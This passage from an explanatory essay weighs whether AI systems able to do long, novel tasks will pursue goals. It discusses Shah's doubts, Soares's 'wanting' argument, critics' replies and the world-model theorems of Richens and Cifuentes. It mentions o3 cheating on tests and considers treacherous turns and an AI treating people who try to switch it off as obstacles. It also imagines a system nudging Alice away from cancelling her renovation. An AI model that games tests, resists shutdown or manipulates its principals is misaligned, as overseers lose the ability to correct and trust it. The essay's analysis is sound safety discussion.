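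A third reason is that reinforcement learning, which then seemed to him the most likely route to AI that exceeds human performance, trains agents to maximise their total reward. In theory, this is a long-term goal. Shah replied in 2019 that agents trained this way mostly repeated what had worked before and failed outside their training situations. He therefore saw no reason to expect a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The agents also learned in separate episodes and had no reason to care about anything after an episode ended. A commenter worried that an agent might learn to value something in later episodes too. Someone answered that an agent that saved money in one episode for the next would score badly, so training would select against it.

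Shah also doubted that this method could produce an AI chief executive. If one attempt at running a company takes five years and training takes 10,000 attempts, the agent needs 50,000 years of experience. He thought developers would probably need a different method, which might not create goal-directed agents.

Developers did find a different method. They now train a language model on text first and then use reinforcement learning on shorter tasks, such as programming problems, where a computer can check the result. The model can learn what a company is from the text, without having to run thousands of them by trial and error. o3's cheating on tests and the attack on Hugging Face show that the resulting systems do more than repeat what worked in training. Shah's description of reinforcement learning is therefore out of date, and so is the reassurance he drew from it about unprecedented behaviour.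 These cases do less to undermine his doubt about tasks that last for years, because they show systems pursuing something within a task and are much weaker evidence of goals that outlast one.

The fourth reason is that the intelligent creatures we know of, humans and perhaps some animals, seem quite goal-directed. Shah considers this a sample of one, or a few if you count octopuses, whose brains evolved separately from ours. Evolution produced all of them by searching blindly through a huge range of possibilities. The example makes him wary of creating AI by a similar search, but he doesn't think it is much evidence about other methods.

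Finally, a goal makes a system easier to predict in new situations. In a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, Shah couldn't predict Carlsen's moves, but he could predict that Carlsen would win. He finds predictability a strange reason to build something whose predictable result may be a catastrophe. Developers can also usually predict a system's behaviour better from how it works than from its goal, as with OpenAI Five.

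### Tasks that nobody has done before

The need to solve unfamiliar problems links capability to goals more directly. Suppose someone asks you to cut a hole in a sheet of paper big enough to climb through. If you have never seen the trick, no habit will help. You imagine a cut, predict what the paper will look like, check whether you would fit through, and try another idea if you wouldn't. Eventually you may think of cutting slits from alternate sides so that the sheet opens into a long loop.

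Habit is enough for familiar tasks, but it fails when circumstances change, as when you set out for the doctor and find yourself on the way to work. A program that already had a list of the 10,000 steps needed to cure cancer could carry them out one by one and stop whenever someone told it to. Nobody has such a list, so an AI system that cures cancer has to look for steps that lead to a cure. This is a strong reason to expect very capable systems to search for actions that would produce a given result. It doesn't follow that they keep any goal afterwards, since a person can work out how to cut a sheet of paper so that they can climb through it, do it, and never think about it again.

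Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He argues that being good at long tasks and acting as if you want things are "more-or-less the same fact". By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps bringing about some outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

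Long tasks require this persistence because they involve many unexpected obstacles. A task might have 50, and after each one the system either returns to its target or pursues something else.

| Chance of returning to the target after each obstacle | Chance of still pursuing it after 50 obstacles |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Some preliminary evidence supports this link. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of abilities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This fits Soares's argument, but better models may just do better on both tests.

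Soares adds that the target needn't be the one the developers chose. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans wanted things like good food and admiring friends, which led to descendants at the time. Once they invented birth control, they could pursue what they wanted while having fewer descendants. An AI system could go wrong in the same way, through goal misgeneralisation. If it has become very good at getting round obstacles, it would treat people who try to switch it off as another obstacle.

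Some critics replied that a system can overcome obstacles without wanting anything in the sense that makes AI dangerous. For instance, a language model could suggest actions while other software carries them out and prompts it for more. They compared the model to an employee who thinks only about today's task and whose manager keeps assigning new ones. One of Soares's defenders agreed that such a system could be very safe, but said it still counted as wanting something.

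This is partly a dispute about a word, but it also matters where the persistence comes from. Suppose a small program prompts a language model every morning for ways to get Alice's kitchen renovated despite yesterday's problems. If Alice deletes the program, the renovation stops, and the model has no lasting goal that would lead it to resist. But if the prompt asks for ways around every obstacle, and Alice starts to doubt the renovation, the model may suggest ways to keep her from cancelling it. The combined system would then resist her even though the model still has no lasting goal.

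A reviewer of Soares's post described three ways danger from systems good at long tasks might be avoided. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity ahead of the task when the two conflict. Its drive to finish might not extend to new situations in a way that makes betraying people attractive. Or people could decide not to build systems that do long tasks by themselves. In the first two, capability still comes with wanting, but what the system wants is different. The third gives up the capability, and companies would have to resist a strong economic incentive to build such systems anyway.

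### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove part of the argument from hard tasks. They consider an agent that receives a goal from outside and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change.

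Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who knows which action the agent would choose for each goal can then work out P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals with 11 subgoals, 0.06 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. The agent's choices therefore contain an accurate model of the world, regardless of how its developers trained it.

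The proof recovers this model by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose a shop answers the telephone 80% of the time, and you want to learn this from Alice's assistant. You give the assistant a goal, which it achieves if it presses button A and the shop then answers at most k of the next 100 calls, or if it presses button B and the shop answers more than k. A good assistant presses B when k is 50 and A when k is 95. If you try every value of k, it switches from B to A at about 80, which tells you how often the shop answers.

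The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided that δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent could toss a coin between the two buttons every time and reveal nothing. The guarantee is weaker for agents that may act at random. With the same P and δ and goals of 201 subgoals, the error is at most 0.066, compared with 0.042 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

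These theorems avoid Shah's objection to coherence arguments because they start from what an agent can achieve. The twitching robot maximises a utility function, but it would fail at nearly every goal it was given, so it needn't know anything about the world. However, the theorems can't show that a capable system has goals of its own, because they assume that the agent is good at reaching whatever goal it receives, and such an agent may drop that goal as soon as it receives another. Richens and colleagues add that they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a model of the world, not that the agent uses it to plan.

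They also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without having such a model. Its choices can show which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. This supports the hope that systems with short horizons lack some of what they would need for long-term planning, but a developer who wants a system to run a company can't use one that looks only one step ahead.

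According to the theorem, an agent that can handle long goals must contain a model of its world, and a planner with an accurate model can use it to pursue any well-defined objective. The agent therefore already has the knowledge needed to pursue a wrong goal competently, whether the error comes from a careless request or from training. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract this knowledge and use it to check the agent's plans, since the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. So far, they have tested the extraction only in small simulated worlds with 20 states and five actions, where the extracted model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.
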